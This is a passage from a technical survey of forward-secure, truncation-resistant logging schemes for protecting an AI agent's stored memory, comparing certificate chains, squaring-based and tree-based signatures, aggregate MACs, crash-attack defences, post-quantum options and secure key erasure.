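2. Before writing entry 1, it generates (*pk*₂, *sk*₂).
3. It signs the contents of entry 1 together with *pk*₂, using *sk*₁, and stores the contents, *pk*₂ and the signature.
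4. It erases *sk*₁ and uses *sk*₂ for entry 2, which introduces *pk*₃, and so on.

A verifier who has *pk*₁ can check entry 1, learn *pk*₂ from it, check entry 2, and continue to the end. The thief who breaks in after entry 5 finds only *sk*₆. He would need *sk*₂ to change the account number in entry 2 without detection, and *sk*₁ to substitute a different *pk*₂.

With Ed25519, the signature and the next public key add 96 bytes to each entry. At about 20,000 signatures a second on one processor core, an agent could check a million entries in under a minute. Because it checks every signature itself, it doesn't need the shortcut that made the delayed-detection attack possible.

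Holt described three versions of Logcrypt, based on a shared secret, on ordinary public-key signatures, and on identity-based signatures. In an identity-based scheme, the signer derives a separate private key for each entry number from one master secret. The verifier needs only the matching master public key, so the log introduces a new public key once per period of *n* entries instead of once per entry. In *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme* (2018), van der Veeken criticises this version because the master secret remains on the machine until the period ends. If the purchasing agent used periods of three entries, the thief could derive the keys for entries 4 and 5 and rewrite both. The signer could prevent this by deriving all the period's private keys at the start, destroying the master secret, and erasing each private key after use.

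If somebody destroys entry 2, which introduces *pk*₃, the verifier has no authenticated key for entry 3 or anything after it. A signer can reduce this risk by keeping extra copies of the signed key changes, which don't need to be secret.

### Bellare and Miner's squaring construction

Bellare and Miner's main scheme keeps signatures short without a chain. It relies on squaring numbers modulo *N* (taking the remainder after division by *N*), which is easy to do but as hard to reverse as factoring *N* into its two primes.

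A toy version with *N* = 7 × 11 = 77 and three epochs shows how it works. The signer picks a secret starting number, 2, and squares it to get each new private key:

*S*₁ = 2² = 4, *S*₂ = 4² = 16, *S*₃ = 16² = 256, which leaves 25.

One more squaring gives 25² = 625, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, so the public key *U* is 9. The signer publishes 77 and 9 and erases the starting number and the factors 7 and 11. For each update, the signer squares the private key and erases the old value.

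Squaring *S*₂ twice gives *U*, so the signer signs an entry in epoch 2 by proving that it knows a fourth root of *U*.

1. It picks a random number *R*, say 3, and computes *Y* = *R*⁴ = 81, which leaves 4.
2. It hashes the epoch number, *Y* and the entry, and takes one bit *c* of the result. Suppose *c* = 1.
3. It computes *Z* = *R* × *S*₂ = 48. (If *c* were 0, *Z* would simply be *R*.)
4. The signature is the epoch number with *Y* and *Z*. The verifier recomputes *c* and checks that *Z*⁴ equals *Y* × *U*. Both sides leave 36.

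A thief who breaks in during epoch 3 has *S*₃ = 25. With *R* = 3 again, the thief gets *Z* = 75. This passes the check for epoch 3, where the verifier only squares *Z*, because 75² and *Y* × *U* = 9 × 9 both leave 4. If the thief relabels the signature as epoch 2, the verifier computes *Z*⁴, which leaves 16, while *Y* × *U* still leaves 4, so the check fails. To forge for epoch 2, the thief needs a square root of 25 modulo 77. Trial and error quickly finds 5 or 16, but nobody can find such a root for an *N* of 3,072 bits without its factors.

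The toy version also lets a forger with no key keep trying until *c* comes out as 0. The real scheme therefore uses a list of secret numbers, with one bit of the hash for each. With 128 of them, a forger's guess succeeds once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. Bellare and Miner proved the scheme forward-secure if factoring is hard and the hash function behaves like a random one.

The list makes the keys large. At 3,072 bits each, 128 numbers take up about 49 kilobytes, and the public key is as long as the private one. Abdalla and Reyzin (2000), in *A New Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme*, shortened the keys considerably, but signing still took time proportional to the total number of epochs. In Bellare and Miner's scheme, the first signature in a year of hourly epochs takes about 8,760 squarings just to compute *Y*. With one-second epochs, it takes more than 31 million squarings. The signer also has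 to choose the number of epochs at the start, which is awkward for an agent that may run for a month or ten years.

Gene Itkis and Leonid Reyzin moved the delay from signing and checking to the key update. Malkin and colleagues estimate that, with 1,000 epochs, one such update takes about a thousand times as many operations as an update in their own scheme. An update that slow may be tolerable once a day, but hardly after every log entry.

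### Trees of keys

Malkin and colleagues build a long-lived scheme by combining short-lived ones. Their "sum" construction joins two key pairs, each generated from its own random seed. The signer publishes only a hash of the two public keys, and erases the second private key but keeps its seed. Each signature includes both public keys, so the verifier can hash them and compare the result with the published hash. When the first epoch ends, the signer erases the first private key, regenerates the second from its seed, and then erases the seed.

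Repeating this operation produces a Merkle tree whose leaves are key pairs. In a tree for eight entries, an agent about to write entry 6 holds that entry's private key and one seed, from which it will generate the keys for entries 7 and 8. The thief gets both and can sign entries 6 to 8. Nothing on the machine can regenerate the first five private keys.

A plain tree has a fixed size, and the signer must generate every leaf before it can compute the root. For a million entries, it must generate a million key pairs before signing the first entry. The full scheme avoids this with a second operation, the product, in which the signer uses a key pair from one tree to sign the public key of another. A small upper tree certifies a series of lower trees with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on leaves, and the signer builds each lower tree only when it is about to be needed. If the upper tree has 128 leaves, the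 scheme can run for 2¹²⁸ − 1 epochs.

Signing requires computing one ordinary signature, and checking requires verifying two and computing a few dozen hashes. With Ed25519 and 32-byte digests, a signature on the millionth entry is about one kilobyte. The average update is fast, but moving to a new lower tree could require generating a million keys at once. The signer can spread this work out by making two leaves of the next tree at every update, which makes the secret state larger.

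| Scheme | Secret state | What each entry needs | Main cost | Number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's stored keys | One key per remaining epoch | A signature and a certificate | Making all keys at the start | Fixed |
| Certificate chain | One key | A signature and the next public key | Checking a late entry requires all earlier links | Unlimited |
| Bellare and Miner's squaring | A list of large numbers | Two large numbers | Signing and checking slow down with more epochs | Fixed |
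| Malkin and colleagues' trees | A few keys, seeds and digests | Two signatures and a few dozen digests | Long signatures; building the next tree | Practically unlimited |

For an agent that stores its whole log and reads it from the beginning, the certificate chain is probably the best choice. Malkin and colleagues dismiss a chain-like scheme of Bellare and Miner's as "very inefficient", which is fair if every signature has to carry the whole chain. A log stores the chain only once. Trees are worth their extra length when somebody needs to check one entry without the others, as when the firm shows the supplier a single payment record, or when part of the log may be missing. (Aggregate signatures, which the next section describes, can save much of the space.)

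### Signers that sleep or run unattended

A key can evolve only while the signer is running. This is a problem for blockchains such as Algorand and Ouroboros, which use forward-secure signatures to stop attackers from rewriting old decisions with the stolen keys of former participants. In *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration*, Nieto, Neu and Ren (2025) object that one version, Ouroboros Genesis, requires participants to keep updating their keys even while offline and counts those who do not as hostile.

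Many agents also run in sessions. Suppose the purchasing agent uses hourly keys and the owner switches it off at 17:20 on Friday. Anyone who copies the disk on Sunday gets Friday's 17:00 key and can use it to forge the last twenty minutes of honest work and to invent entries for every hour since. The agent can avoid the first problem by closing the epoch and updating its key before it shuts down. It can limit the second by signing a shutdown marker, but the verifier then needs a way to know that no later entries are genuine.

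A password can protect a forward-secure key file on a stolen disk, although scheduled key updates complicate this slightly. *Forward-Secure Signatures in Untrusted Update Environments* (Libert, Quisquater and Yung, 2007) describes schemes in which software updates an encrypted private key on schedule and needs a second secret only to sign. The simplest method signs every message twice, once with the forward-secure key and once with an ordinary key regenerated from the second secret. This suits a person who types a password before signing a contract. An unattended agent must keep the second secret available all the time, so the method protects it from malware that copies files but not from an intruder who can read its memory or control the signer.

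### Where the verifier gets the public key

If the agent stores *pk*₁ in the same directory as its log, an intruder can generate a new key pair, write a false history from entry 1 onwards, sign each entry while evolving the new private key correctly, and replace *pk*₁ with the new public key. When the agent restarts, it checks the false log against the new public key and finds no error. Forward security does not prevent this, because the intruder does not need to break the signature scheme or steal an old private key.

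The agent must therefore get the public key from somewhere the intruder could not write to, such as a read-only system image built before the agent first ran, or a configuration that the operator supplies at each start. The checking program must also come from such a place, since an intruder who can replace a public key can often replace the code that reads it. Forward-secure signatures make the task easier because the public key never changes, so the owner has to register it only once. Malkin and colleagues note that it is difficult to frequently register new keys in a place that is both public and trusted.

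Outside verifiers face the same risk if they download the key from a server. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda warns that a compromised key server could give fake keys to chosen victims with little chance of being caught. *Key Transparency* (2023), an Internet standards draft, describes a remedy for messaging services. The service must record every user's public keys in an append-only log, where users can see any key that somebody else has attached to their account. The log exposes a substitution only if someone checks it. An agent's operator would need to watch the entries for the agent's key, because the intruder might control the agent.

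### When the algorithm fails

All of these schemes assume that nobody can work out a private key from its public key. If an attacker can, erasing private keys does not protect the log. In a certificate chain, the attacker computes *sk*₁ from *pk*₁ and rewrites the log from the first entry. In Bellare and Miner's scheme, the attacker factors *N* and takes as many square roots as necessary. In a tree, each signature includes the public key of its leaf, so the attacker can compute the private key for that epoch and sign something else. The attacker needs access to the agent's machine only to plant the forged log.

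AI has recently made such attacks easier to find. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, used two HAWK-256 public keys to recover private keys that could sign as well as the originals, in a few hours on one server. HAWK was a candidate for standardisation by NIST, the US standards agency, and no deployed system used it. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical method.

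In a December 2026 joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods or named the algorithms. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027. These post-quantum algorithms mainly replace RSA and elliptic-curve schemes such as Ed25519, so designers of new logs have good reason to plan for Ed25519's failure even though nobody has publicly broken it.

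An evolving-key MAC gives some insurance against a failure of the signature scheme, because it has no public key from which an attacker could compute a private one. It adds only 32 bytes to an entry. An agent could put a MAC beside each signature and leave the initial secret with its operator. If the signature scheme fails, the operator can still check the log, though the agent can no longer check it alone.

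### Hash-based signatures

The most cautious replacement for Ed25519 relies only on a hash function. Leslie Lamport's original one-time signature shows how this works. For each bit of a message's digest, the signer generates two random secrets and publishes their hashes. To sign the message, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, according to the bit's value. A forger would need secrets that the signer never revealed to sign a different message.

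XMSS and LMS, two hash-based schemes, put many compact one-time keys under a Merkle tree and use each key once. They can provide forward security if the signer destroys used keys and everything that could regenerate them. An implementation that keeps one master seed for the whole tree is not forward-secure. Restoring an agent from a backup is also dangerous, because the agent may sign two different entries with the same one-time key. An attacker could then combine the secrets revealed by the two signatures to forge another.

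For very long logs, these schemes become slow and their signatures become large. Yavuz and Behnia's *FROG* (2022) instead applied Malkin and colleagues' tree construction to several quantum-resistant signatures, including Dilithium, the lattice scheme from which NIST developed its standard ML-DSA. They compared a version for 2⁶⁴ signatures with XMSS-MT, the multi-tree form of XMSS, set up for 2⁶⁰. With Dilithium, a signature took 13,624 bytes, against 27,688 for XMSS-MT with 12 layers, and signing was about 15 times faster. The drawback was the size of the private state, which reached 715,840 bytes in the versions built on hash-based signatures, about 18 times the largest for XMSS-MT.

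A certificate chain is smaller here too. At its lowest security level, ML-DSA has 1,312-byte public keys and 2,420-byte signatures, so each entry would grow by about 3.7 kilobytes, compared with 96 bytes for Ed25519. The log of an agent that writes a thousand entries a day would grow by less than 4 extra megabytes daily. A chain could also use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions and doesn't require the signer to keep track of used keys. Its shortest signatures are about 7.9 kilobytes.

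### Confidence in the lattice standards

ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems far faster than expected for lattices with the kind of algebraic structure ML-DSA uses. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not threaten the standard at present. Attacking even ML-DSA's smallest version this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is much more work than the older attacks need, and those are already infeasible.

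The result shows that enlarging each structured component of the lattice would raise security against quantum computers much more slowly than designers had believed. ML-DSA instead keeps the size of its components fixed and reaches higher security levels by adding more of them. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will apply to the standards themselves. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also found that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

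On 3 December, NIST (2026) remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Eight large technology companies had backed the same move the day before in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography do not affect the new standards. On this evidence, ML-DSA is a safer choice than Ed25519 for a log that people will still rely on in ten years, but a less certain one than it seemed in October.

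The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. In a log, the agent would sign each entry with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and the verifier would require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes. The agent must update and erase the two private keys together, because a thief who finds an old key for one scheme would only have to break the other.

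The panel also advises designing systems so that operators can replace a failing scheme quickly, the subject of NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025). In a certificate chain, an entry signed with Ed25519 can introduce an ML-DSA public key for the next entry, but if Ed25519 later fails, an attacker can forge that entry and introduce a different ML-DSA key. The owner should therefore give verifiers the new public key directly, as with *pk*₁, and have the agent sign a digest of the entire old log with the new private key, both before anyone can forge Ed25519 signatures. Once forgery is possible, the old entries are only as trustworthy as the evidence that they existed in the same form before the break, such as a time-stamp from an outside witness.

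## Deleted endings and aggregate signatures

An evolving key does not stop a thief from truncating a log, that is, deleting its most recent entries so that the shortened log still passes verification. A thief has good reason to do this, because the last entries before the theft are the most likely to record the break-in.

In the purchasing example, suppose entry 4 records an order confirmation from an unfamiliar address, and entry 5 records a delivery notice whose attachment installed the malware that copied the key. The thief cannot rewrite either entry, since the agent has destroyed the keys for both. But the thief can delete them, leaving a log that ends at entry 3 and contains only genuine entries. The three tags match, the chain has no gap, and the numbers run from 1 to 3. The problem also affects deployed software. Dörre and Ottenhues found several vulnerabilities in the forward-secure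 log sealing of journald, the default logging system in almost all modern Linux distributions.

### When a verifier can notice a missing ending

Ma and Tsudik argue that both founding designs allow truncation. In Schneier and Kelsey's log, each chain value covers only the entries up to that point, so nothing in the file authenticates its length. The trusted machine cannot detect the cut unless it has the expected number of entries. It could calculate that number if the logging machine wrote entries at a fixed rate, but most loggers write only when something happens. Ma and Tsudik make the same criticism of Bellare and Yee's scheme and of Logcrypt. Van der Veeken points out that a thief can even delete whole periods from a Logcrypt log, because the verifier does not know how many there were.

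Bellare and Yee proposed two ways to detect a deleted ending. One is to close each epoch with a marker that contains the number of entries in it. If epochs follow the clock, the verifier can work out how many markers there should be. For example, if an agent uses hourly keys and the last marker in its log is from 11:00, a verifier checking at 15:30 can tell that four markers are missing.

They also propose a live test in which the verifier sends the signer a fresh random message and requires it to log the message and advance to the next epoch. The message must be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

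With a new key for every entry, this test works even if the thief is running the machine. A thief who has cut the log back to entry 3 must log the random message as entry 4, which requires *A*₄. The thief has only *A*₆, and using it would leave a gap where entries 4 and 5 should be. With hourly keys, the test is weaker. Entries 4 and 5 belong to the hour that was still open when the key was stolen, so the thief holds their key. The thief can delete both, log the random message as a new entry 4, and close the hour with a false count of one. The test then detects only cuts that reach into an hour that had closed before the theft.

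Ma and Tsudik are therefore right when the verifier has only the file, such as an auditor with an emailed copy or an investigator with the disk of a dead machine, while Bellare and Yee are right when the verifier can reach a running signer or knows what the log should contain by a given time.

An agent that checks its own memory after a restart is better able to detect a deleted ending than Ma and Tsudik's argument suggests. If the agent uses a certificate chain, in which each entry introduces the next public key, and a thief deletes entries 4 and 5, the agent still holds the private key for entry 6, but the shortened log ends by introducing the public key for entry 4. A program that compares the two keys will detect the mismatch, and the thief cannot supply the private key for entry 4. The thief's best option is to destroy the agent's key as well and make the damage look like a disk failure.

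### One running value for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik (2007), in *Forward-Secure Sequential Aggregate Authentication*, proposed a different remedy, originally for wireless sensors that may hold their readings for a long time before they can upload them. The signer replaces the separate tags with a single value that covers every entry so far. An attacker who steals the key and wants to delete the latest entries would need the earlier value that covered only the remaining ones, which the signer has already overwritten. They call the method FssAgg, and its MAC version works as follows.

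1. The signer generates the first key, *A*₁, and gives the verifier a copy. Its first running value is the tag on entry 1: *μ*₁ = MAC(*A*₁, *m*₁).
2. For each later entry, it computes a tag, *t*ᵢ = MAC(*A*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ).
3. It hashes the tag into the running value, *μ*ᵢ = H(*μ*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *t*ᵢ), and overwrites the old value.
4. It derives *A*ᵢ₊₁ from *A*ᵢ with a one-way function, then erases *A*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ.

The verifier repeats the whole calculation from *A*₁ and compares the result with the value in the file.

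A thief who breaks in after entry 5 finds the five entries, *μ*₅ and *A*₆. To end the log at entry 3, the thief needs *μ*₃, which can only be obtained by inverting the hash function twice from *μ*₅ or by recomputing *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, whose keys the agent has erased. The thief can continue from *μ*₅, which leaves entries 4 and 5 in the log permanently, or start a new running value, which the verifier will reject.

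Ma and Tsudik keep Schneier and Kelsey's start-up registration and closing entry, but their running value is only 32 bytes, however long the log is.

This protection depends on the signer erasing old running values as carefully as old keys. That is easy to overlook because a running value is not a secret in the usual sense, and after entry 3 the agent would have shown *μ*₃ to any auditor who asked. But if a nightly backup copied the agent's directory at that point and the thief finds it, the thief can delete entries 4 and 5 and replace *μ*₅ with *μ*₃, and the log still passes verification. Zhao and colleagues found this weakness in KennyLoggings, an earlier system for logging operating-system events that stores its tags in readable form beside the entries, and showed that an attacker in their security game defeats it every time.

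Hirose and Shikata (2019), in *Provable Security of the Ma-Tsudik Forward-Secure Sequential Aggregate MAC Scheme*, noted that the security of the MAC version was still an open question twelve years after its publication. They proved a slight variant secure under standard assumptions.

As with any MAC, its verifiers can also forge the log. Ma and Tsudik limit this risk by keeping two running values with separate keys, one for ordinary verifiers and one for the trusted machine. A dishonest verifier can then deceive other verifiers but not the trusted machine. An agent that must check its own memory still needs a public-key version.

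### Aggregates that anyone can check

In Ma and Tsudik's public-key version, the signer registers a public key with a certificate authority, stores the certificate as the first entry, and keeps one aggregate signature for the whole log. The signer can update the private key only a fixed number of times. When the updates run out, the signer uses the last private key to certify a new public key and continues logging.

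The easiest scheme of this kind to follow is BAF, short for blind-aggregate-forward, which Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, designed for devices with little computing power. For each entry the signer has two secret numbers, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, each made by hashing the one before. It hashes the entry with its position to get a number *d*ᵢ, and computes

*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ (mod *q*),

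where *q* is a large prime. It adds *s*ᵢ to a running total and then erases *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. The public key contains two points on an elliptic curve for each entry, *a*ᵢG and *b*ᵢG, where G is a fixed point. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover the secret numbers from these points. The verifier multiplies the total by G and checks that the result equals the sum of *d*ᵢ(*a*ᵢG) + *b*ᵢG over all the entries.

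In a toy example with *q* = 101, the five signatures are 40, 17, 62, 35 and 80. They add up to 234, which is 32 modulo 101, and the thief sees only the 32. To drop entries 4 and 5, the thief would have to subtract 35 and 80, but the agent has erased both.

With only a single total, a supplier who wants to check one payment record has to process the entire log. Keeping the individual signatures in the file beside the total would avoid this, but it makes truncation possible again. The thief can read 35 and 80 from the file, subtract them from 32, and get −83, or 18 modulo 101, which is the correct total for entries 1 to 3. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2017) warn of the same problem in *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures*.

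The property missing here is what Ma and Tsudik call immutability, meaning that nobody can compute a new valid aggregate from existing signatures. Van der Veeken describes their repair for the MAC version. The signer begins with a dummy entry 0, hashes its tag *t*₀ into the running value, and never stores that tag. A thief who reads *t*₁ to *t*₅ in the file still cannot compute the running value for only the first three entries, because the calculation starts from *t*₀. This works only because nobody can undo the hash. It would fail for a sum like BAF's, because the thief could subtract the last signatures from the total without knowing the first term. Yavuz and colleagues' variant FI-BAF instead gives each entry a signature that can be checked individually, besides the one for the whole log.

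### Hartung's attacks

By 2012 there were several public-key aggregate signature schemes for logs, most with security proofs. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke three of them with four attacks. Two attacks were on LogFAS, a scheme by Yavuz and colleagues meant to reduce the verifier's work and storage. The other two were on BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg, which Ma built from the forward-secure signatures of Bellare and Miner and of Abdalla and Reyzin, respectively.

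*Accountability of Things* (2023), which presents a logging scheme for smart devices, reports leaked secrets in FssAgg and forged signatures in LogFAS. *EmLog* reports that the attacks recover the secret key and forge logs, and that the schemes should no longer be used. A leaked signing secret is about the worst failure possible here, because the design is meant to limit what a thief can do with a key. Hartung's *Implementation of the attacks on the bm-fssagg and ar-fssagg signature schemes* (2023) provides working code for the attacks on the two FssAgg schemes.

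Hartung found errors in the proofs that had seemed to rule out such attacks, so the attacks did not depend on users violating a hidden assumption. By then, the two FssAgg schemes had been in print for nine years and LogFAS for five. The attacks were on Ma's aggregate versions of the Bellare-Miner and Abdalla-Reyzin signatures, not on the underlying signatures.

In *Compact and Resilient Cryptographic Tools for Digital Forensics*, Seyitoglu, Yavuz and Ozmen (2020) call BLS-FssAgg the only secure public-key version of FssAgg. Its public key grows with the number of log entries, and checking is slow. Checking a log of 10,000 entries took five and a half minutes on Ma and Tsudik's laptop in 2008.

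### What became of BAF

Hartung's attacks did not affect BAF, but *BAFi* (Kampanakis and Yavuz, 2015) had already reported a different weakness in it. BAF's arithmetic is modulo *q*, so two values of *d*ᵢ that differ by *q* give the same signature, and an attacker could substitute one for the other unnoticed. *BAFi* fixes this by shortening the hash by one bit and having the verifier reject any *d*ᵢ that is not smaller than *q*.

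The weakness looks limited for a log with readable entries, because the attacker would have to find a false entry whose hash matches the original's modulo *q*. That should be about as hard as breaking the hash function. The weakness matters more when the log stores only hashes to protect people's privacy, an option that BAFi offers.

Seyitoglu and colleagues still treated BAF as sound in 2020, and as the fastest scheme of its type. They objected that the signer has to fix the number of entries in advance and that the public key grows with that number. Their replacement, CORE, uses one 64-byte public key for each batch of entries and joins the batches with Malkin and colleagues' trees, so the log can grow practically without limit. A sealing step lets the verifier check a batch before it is full.

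| Scheme | Who can check the log | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| FssAgg with MACs | Holders of the first key | Slight variant proved secure in 2019 |
| BLS-FssAgg | Anyone | Considered secure; slow, with a public key that grows with the log |
| BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg | Anyone | Broken in 2017 |
| LogFAS | Anyone | Broken in 2017 |
| BAF | Anyone | Substitution weakness repaired in BAFi; large public key |
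| CORE | Anyone | Proved secure by its designers; small public key |

Yavuz helped design BAF, BAFi and CORE, as well as LogFAS, whose proof turned out to be wrong. The favourable assessments of BAF therefore come largely from one of its designers, which makes them weak evidence for trusting it with a log that people may need to rely on for years. BAF and CORE also depend on the same kind of mathematics as Ed25519, so if Ed25519 were broken, they probably would be too.

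For most agents, the space BAF saves is not worth the risk. With a 256-bit curve, an agent that checks its own log has to store about 64 bytes of BAF public key per entry, compared with 96 bytes per entry for a certificate chain with Ed25519. A simpler design would keep the certificate chain, so that the agent can check individual entries, and add a single 32-byte running MAC whose first key only the operator holds. The operator could then detect truncation from the file alone, without relying on an untested signature scheme.

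### A definition that covers truncation

Zhao and colleagues give the clearest formal account of why a running MAC value resists truncation. They define a MAC combiner as a MAC together with an operation, written ⊞, that joins two tags into one of the same length. The signer starts from zero and computes

*T*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ₋₁ ⊞ MAC(*K*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ),

with a fresh key for each entry. The security game has three steps.

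1. The attacker chooses a list of *q* messages.
2. The attacker sees the final value, *T*_q, but none of the individual tags or earlier values.
3. The attacker presents a different list of at most *q* messages and a value *T*. The attacker wins if *T* is the correct combined tag for that list under the same keys.

A shortened list counts as different, so truncation is one way for the attacker to win the security game. An older definition, Katz and Lindell's aggregate MAC, doesn't cover truncation. In their game, the attacker sees the individual tags and has to predict a combined tag. Anyone can compute the combined tag for entries 1 to 3 from those individual tags, so producing it doesn't show whether the scheme is secure. A logging scheme could therefore satisfy that definition without being proven to resist truncation.

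Zhao and colleagues prove that a combiner is secure if the MAC's tags look random and the operation is commutative (the order of the two tags makes no difference) and invertible (it can be undone). Write *τ* for the length of a tag in bits and ε(MAC) for the attacker's advantage in telling tags from random strings. The chance of winning is then at most

ε(MAC) + 1/2^τ.

Exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit, meets both conditions. The combined tags for all five entries and for the first three differ by *t*₄ XOR *t*₅. To a thief who has neither tag nor the key, that difference looks random, and a guess at a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

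XOR is safe here even though anyone can undo it, as they can the addition that caused problems in BAF. In both cases, the total is safe only if the signer erases the individual values. If the signer kept *t*₄ and *t*₅ in the file, the thief could remove them from an XOR total just as easily. Ma and Tsudik's hashing step is neither commutative nor invertible, so this theorem does not apply to it, and it relies instead on the proof by Hirose and Shikata.

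### One damaged entry

When a single value authenticates the whole log, changing one character in entry 1 makes the check fail, and the verifier can't tell which part of the log is wrong. Hartung and colleagues describe the result as a log in which everything is untrusted.

This may be a bigger problem for an agent than for a human investigator, who can still read a doubtful log and compare it with other evidence. Suppose the purchasing agent is programmed to ignore any memory that fails verification. An attacker who cannot forge an entry could still damage any one of them, and the agent would then ignore the owner's rule that large payments need approval, even if the entry containing that rule is intact.

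Hartung and colleagues address this with a fault-tolerant aggregate, in which the signer keeps several aggregate signatures over overlapping groups of entries. In their small example, four signatures cover six entries. The table shows what happens if someone damages entry 2.

| Entries in the group | Check |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 6 | Passes |
| 1, 2, 5 | Fails |
| 2, 3, 4 | Fails |
| 3, 5, 6 | Passes |

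The verifier can confirm entries 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the two groups that pass, so the damage must be in entry 2. If someone damages entry 6 as well, all four groups fail and the verifier can confirm nothing.

Larger logs need a more systematic way to assign entries to groups. Hartung and colleagues use polynomials to do this. For a log of 10,000 entries, their method puts each entry in 23 groups, and no two entries share more than two groups. Eleven damaged entries can therefore spoil at most 22 of the groups that contain any given sound entry, so at least one group still verifies and confirms that the entry is sound. The signer stores 529 aggregate signatures instead of 10,000 individual ones. The same method tolerates two damaged entries in a log of 100 with 25 signatures, and five in a log of 1,000 with 121 signatures.

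These limits are ample for disk errors but not for sabotage, because an attacker with write access can damage more than eleven entries. An agent that stores every signature separately can lose any number of entries and still check the rest, if it also keeps copies of the signed key changes. Fault-tolerant aggregates make sense when a log is too large to store every signature separately.

Zhao and colleagues' logger, Nitro, uses a method with less overhead. It periodically combines its running tag with a secret mask and saves the result in the log. The signer derives the mask from the same evolving state as its keys, then erases the mask. The thief cannot remove the mask from a saved tag, so they cannot use the tag to truncate the log. When the final check fails, the auditor finds the last saved tag that still matches and accepts the honest signer's entries up to that point. If Nitro saved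 a tag after entry 3 and someone later damaged entry 4, the first three entries would remain usable.

Every saved tag covers the log from its beginning, so an attacker who damages entry 1 invalidates them all. Zhao and colleagues accept that an attacker can modify anything still in ordinary storage. They argue that their method is most useful when entries soon move to hardware that nobody can overwrite, because any damage is then likely to be near the end of the log.

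### Hiding a deletion behind a crash

All of these checks assume that the verifier can require a complete log and a valid final value, but an uncompromised machine that loses power may have neither. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, Blass and Noubir showed in 2017 that this let attackers get around every existing secure log. The attacker deletes or alters entries and then crashes the machine on purpose, so that the damage looks like the result of an ordinary failure.

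Ordinary crashes leave logs in a confusing state. New entries wait in temporary memory before they reach the disk, and a crash erases any that are still waiting. Overwriting a value means storing the new copy and deleting the old one, which the operating system may do in either order. If it deletes the old copy first, a crash between the two steps can leave neither. The current key and the running value of an aggregate scheme are particularly at risk of being lost this way because the signer replaces both with every entry.

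If a crash can destroy up to *c* entries, the verifier must therefore treat the last *c* entries in the file as unreliable and accept that up to *c* more may be missing. With *c* = 2 and a log that ends at entry 3, entries 2 to 5 are all in doubt. The thief can delete entries 4 and 5, destroy the running value and the key, and cut the power. If the verifier accepts the log, the truncation succeeds, but rejecting it would mean also rejecting untampered logs after every power failure.

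Blass and Noubir's defence, SLiC, encrypts each entry and stores the entries in a shuffled order that looks random to anyone without the secret, so an attacker who breaks in once cannot tell which entries record the attack. Van der Veeken explains that the shuffling also helps the verifier distinguish a crash from deliberate deletion, since an ordinary crash destroys the newest entries while an attacker who deletes blindly destroys random ones.

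This defence suits agents poorly because an agent may search its memory many times an hour, and each keyword search requires recovering the whole log. Even reading a single entry requires reversing the shuffling and the encryption. SLiC also fails against an adaptive attacker, who can watch the file as it grows. By comparing the file before and after each new entry, the attacker learns where the entry went and can later restore the log to an earlier state.

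*Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* proposes two evolving keys instead, and leaves the entries readable. One key changes with every entry and the other at random intervals. If the slower key has changed since entry 3, the attacker cannot restore its earlier value, and the verifier can detect the mismatch. If it has not changed, the deletion may succeed. Adding more keys that change at different rates further reduces the attacker's chances of success.

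The two keys must be stored in a small protected memory that the attacker cannot read until the system is compromised. The paper shows that some memory of this kind is necessary, because an attacker who could see the keys after every entry could save an old key and use it later. An agent on an ordinary server would need a trusted hardware module for this.

An agent can also reduce the allowance for entries lost in a crash that makes the attack possible. It writes far fewer entries than an operating system, so it has time to wait after each one until the disk confirms that the new entry, running value and key are saved, and only then delete the old copies. If the disk reports its writes correctly, a genuine crash can then lose at most the entry in progress, so a verifier who can tell that two are missing has good reason to suspect tampering.

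## Destroying old keys and sealing entries in time

The schemes described so far protect an entry only if the signer's old keys no longer exist anywhere and the signer sealed the entry, by destroying the key that authenticated it, before the attacker arrived. Security proofs assume both conditions. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody can recover a value once a program has overwritten it. On a real computer, that depends on compilers, disks and backup software that the logging program does not control.

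### Erasing a key from memory and disk

Programs usually overwrite a key with zeros once they have finished with it. But compilers remove writes that don't affect the program's later results, so the key may stay in memory. Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, warn of this risk in KennyLoggings, which prepares 200,000 keys in advance and has to wipe each one after use. Their own logger, QuickLog, writes each new key over the old one. The program will read the new key later, so the compiler has to keep the write. Programmers can also call a wiping function that compilers may not remove, such as the one added in the 2023 C standard.

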